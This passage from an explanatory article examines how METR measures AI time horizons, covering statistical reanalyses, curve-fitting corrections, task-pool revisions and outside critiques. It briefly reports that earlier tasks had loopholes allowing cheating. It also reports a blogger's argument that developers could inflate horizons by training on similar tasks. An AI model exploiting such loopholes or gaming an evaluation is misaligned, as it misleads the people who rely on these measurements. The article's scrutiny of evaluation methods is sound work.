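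An invented example shows what a flat stretch does to a horizon. Suppose a 3-minute task has a difficulty of 2.0, a 30-minute task 2.2 and a 5-hour task 4.2, and three models have exactly those abilities. With a slope of 1, their chances of success are:

| Model's horizon | 3-minute task | 30-minute task | 5-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 50% | 45% | 10% |
| 30 minutes | 55% | 50% | 12% |
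| 5 hours | 90% | 88% | 50% |

The horizon grows tenfold at each step, so the two steps would look equally large on METR's logarithmic chart. But the first step hardly changes what the model can do, while the second makes it far more capable.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them into minutes. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the new horizons did. METR's chart therefore seems a good record of how the models compare on these tasks, but it is less reliable for telling how many minutes of human work a model from the GPT-4 period could handle.

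### Five questions about an outside scale

Nguyen and Fithian call the general method capability anchoring. An evaluator estimates task difficulties and model abilities from results, works out how difficulty relates to an outside annotation, and reports the annotation value at which a model has an even chance of succeeding. The Lexile system for reading, which predates METR's measure, uses a similar idea. The Epoch Capabilities Index has no such anchor, so it can combine many kinds of benchmark, but a point on its scale has no obvious meaning to someone outside the field.

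They propose five questions for any scale of this kind:

1. Are the tasks representative, so that solving them shows the ability the evaluator means?
2. Are one number for a task's difficulty and one for a model's ability enough to describe the results?
3. Does the annotation mean the same thing for every task, capture what the evaluator wants, and have little measurement error?
4. Does the annotation predict how difficult tasks are for AI?
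5. Do equal steps on the scale mean equal changes in difficulty everywhere?

Their analysis covers only questions 4 and 5. It assumes good answers to the first three, which many critiques of the time horizon address. Human time predicts difficulty well across METR's whole pool but poorly between 2 and 30 minutes, so equal steps in human time are not equal steps in difficulty in that range. They warn that another flat or steep stretch could appear if METR adds longer tasks.

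### How METR's own choices move the result

In March 2026, METR's Alexander Barry published checks after METR found an error in how it fitted its curves. The procedure had included a penalty that made every curve too shallow. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

The shape of the curve can also shorten a model's horizon when its results improve. Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, occasionally failed very easy tasks. METR's curve gives a strong model almost no chance of failing such tasks, so these failures make the fitted curve shallower. A shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the horizon is longer. When Barry changed the data so that the model had solved every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

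He tried several other changes on the same model:

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 11 h 59 min |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
| All tasks, adjusted for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

The drop on private tasks came almost entirely from leaving out the public RE-Bench problems, on which the model did far better than its predecessor. These problems involve optimisation, at which the model is generally strong. The evidence suggests that memorised answers don't explain the drop. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench problems. Five tasks seem to have added several hours to the horizon because the pool has so few long tasks.

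The noise adjustment is more speculative. Barry added further noise to the human times, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to estimate the horizon without noise. The longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates, so it makes sense that the correction lowers the horizon, but he could not rule out a true reduction anywhere from 0% to 60% for leading models.

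Barry also left out one task family at a time and predicted each model's results on it. The curve with a shared slope predicted best, as Nguyen and Fithian also found in a later comparison. He concluded that most reasonable changes to the analysis lower the 50% horizons of recent models and often raise the 80% horizons, but that the estimates stay within METR's wide intervals. He thinks the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than the choice of analysis.

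### A new pool and a faster trend

In its January 2026 revision, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, and changed the definition or the human completion time of 53 others. The pool grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31.

The estimate of the leading horizon's doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, raising the implied growth in a year from about tenfold to about seventeenfold. The estimate since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR had not retested the oldest models, so the old and new trends shared their earliest points.

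The estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. One version of GPT-4 went from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and GPT-5 went from 138 minutes to 214. The GPT-4 estimates are in or near the flat stretch, where a small difference in results can change the horizon a lot.

METR attributes the steeper trend to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new tasks, which it calls a natural consequence of having no rigid rule for selecting them. Most of the changes to existing tasks fixed confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that allowed cheating. These are good reasons for a revision, and METR published the old and new estimates side by side. Still, METR knew how models had done on the old tasks when it revised the pool. A fixed rule for admitting tasks would have made it easier to separate the effect of the revision from a real change in the pace of progress.

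The software that runs the tests matters too. With the old tasks unchanged, moving to a new testing system changed GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 minutes to 164. Both changes were well within the intervals.

### Few tasks at the lengths that mattered

During 2025, the leading models' horizons were mostly between one and four hours. The blogger shash42 pointed out in *How to game the METR plot* that the original pool had only 14 tasks in that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours and none of the six lasting two to four hours, which were mostly cybersecurity contests. METR's curve gave the model a horizon of 59 minutes.

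With so few tasks, solving one or two more can raise a horizon considerably. The topics of the tasks are public, so a developer could get this gain by training on similar contests and machine-learning problems, even without intending to affect METR's chart. shash42 also found much the same trend using only each model's overall accuracy, and suspected that the choice of curve made exponential growth almost inevitable.

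A METR employee replied that a quite different curve also gave an exponential trend. The trend arises because the tasks are spread roughly evenly over a logarithmic scale of length and the models' scores have risen at a steady rate. shash42 largely accepted this point. METR's Kwa agreed with the objection about the number of tasks. METR had published a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from under 2 hours to over 20, and Kwa wrote that he did not know whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

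Kwa still defends the long-run trend, in which models' time horizons double every six to seven months. The defence is reasonable, because a twofold error in one model's horizon barely changes a trend that spans several orders of magnitude. But this argument does not support conclusions drawn from a single new point on the chart, or claims that progress sped up over a few months.

The problem grew as models improved. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports an interval for Claude Opus 4.6 that ran from 5 to 66 hours, although no task in the pool is longer than 30 hours. Estimating an upper limit requires tasks that the model fails, and few of those remained. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

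### Other kinds of work

A horizon measured on software tasks need not apply to other work. In follow-up work, METR found fairly similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight. In some areas, human time is only weakly related to AI success. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding of this for understanding videos, and another study that found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a set of mathematical programming problems. It treats the resulting horizons as summaries of that benchmark alone, because they depend on the benchmark's human times and mix of problems.

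Even within AI research, tasks of similar length can differ greatly in difficulty. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The rate also varied by kind of work: 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

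In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses company data to argue that METR's measure greatly overstates what AI can do at work. He calculates an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible requests. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

Part of this gap arises because METR's times are for people new to a project, and Naam accepts that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. A full tenfold difference would still leave a gap of about three to four times. Some of that may be prediction error, because Naam compares the company data with horizons predicted from a general capability index, not with horizons measured on METR's tasks. The comparison is good evidence against reading METR's hours as hours of ordinary research work, but weaker evidence about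 the measure itself.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin makes the related objection that METR's tasks are scored automatically, involve no other agents and rarely punish mistakes, and that the people METR timed were a small and biased sample. METR had itself listed the ways its tasks differ from real work, and its original study found that models did worse on messier tasks. On the sample, Kwa acknowledges that top engineers would be faster. He says different conventions for human times could shift horizons by more than a factor of 1.25, and that consistency mattered most.

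In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new results for work relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The new tasks address the criticism that METR tested only work with clear answers, but combining them with the old ones in a single horizon would require new decisions about weights.

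### What an outside reader could check

METR's published material allows a check at nearly every step:

| Step | Available to outsiders | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A definition and answers to common misreadings | Does a headline claim more than the definition? |
| Tasks | Topics of the HCAST tasks, and about 15% of all tasks in full | How many tasks lie near the model's horizon, and what are they about? |
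| Human times | A time for every task | Does the horizon depend on tasks that METR did not time? |
| Weights | The family of every task | Does the result change with weights by task or by family? |
| Curve | Analysis code and the outcome of every run | Does another curve predict held-out families better? |
| Revisions | Estimates from both pools and a dated log of corrections | Did old and new models move in opposite directions? |
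| Range | An interval for each model and the warning above 16 hours | Are there enough tasks that the model fails? |

Anyone can do some of these checks in a few minutes, such as reading the interval next to a model's horizon before repeating the number. Others need statistical skill, as in Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis, which the public data made possible.

METR keeps most of the tasks private to prevent developers from training on them, so readers have to trust that those tasks are fair and that their scoring works. METR says it lacks the capacity to test every notable release, so a model missing from the chart may be stronger than those on it.

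ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while the horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that doubles every human time also doubles every horizon without changing the doubling time, but an error that grows with task length would change it. If METR's most skilled people attempted the hardest tasks, for example, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the chart would understate how quickly horizons have grown. ErnestScribbler could not use the published data to test for this kind of error and has asked METR for the records that would settle the question.
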